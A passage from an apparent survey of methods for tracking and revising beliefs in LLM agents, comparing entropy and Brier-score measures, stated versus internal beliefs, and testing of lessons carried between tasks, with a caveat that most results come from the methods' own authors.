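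Reviewing beliefs on a fixed schedule is only a fallback, since an agent can also review a belief after an edit, a compaction or a result that would be unlikely if the belief were true. Nakayashiki's instruction to check remembered constraints worked this way. But if the model misreads the same evidence at every review, more frequent reviews use more compute without correcting the belief.

### Better scores and better revision

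Most of these gains are in task scores. Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring belief revision by tracking entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are at 50% each, and 0.47 bits when they are at 90% and 10%. It fell faster with EvoSCM than with random experiments or free-form edits. However, entropy falls by the same amount whether an agent becomes sure of the right hypothesis or the wrong one, and it rises when an agent correctly lowers its confidence in a wrong hypothesis from 90% to 50%.

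Comparing beliefs with the truth avoids this problem. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two trained forecasting agents by their Brier score, the average squared error behind the Brier Index (lower is better). On 229 questions, one agent improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded beliefs. The other agent's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

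Even an accurate test of a model's written beliefs may be misleading about the model itself. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's internal beliefs can be substantially more accurate than the ones it states. When they are, the written belief state is less accurate than what the model could have used. Replacing the model's judgement with an explicit update rule may not help either, since doing so made Murphy's forecasts less accurate.

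*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the opposite failure for lessons that an agent carries between tasks. The agent adopts a proposed lesson temporarily and tries it on new tasks, on cases meant to refute it, and on archived cases that show whether it damages earlier abilities. It then keeps, refines or rejects the lesson. Damage to earlier abilities fell to 1.3%, and 3.6% of the lessons it kept were harmful. The method needs tasks with verifiable results, and it adds test runs for every lesson.

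The results for Progression of States, LAMB, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, EvoSCM, Singh's memory and Tang and colleagues' method all come from the people who built them. In several cases they also adapted the methods they compared against. For example, Luo and colleagues ran the compression method ACON without its learned guidelines because their benchmarks had no training tasks to learn them from. At least one outside paper has tested Murphy's forecasting belief state. *AlphaBet* (2026) adapts it to the model GLM-4.5-Air as a baseline for a different forecasting agent.
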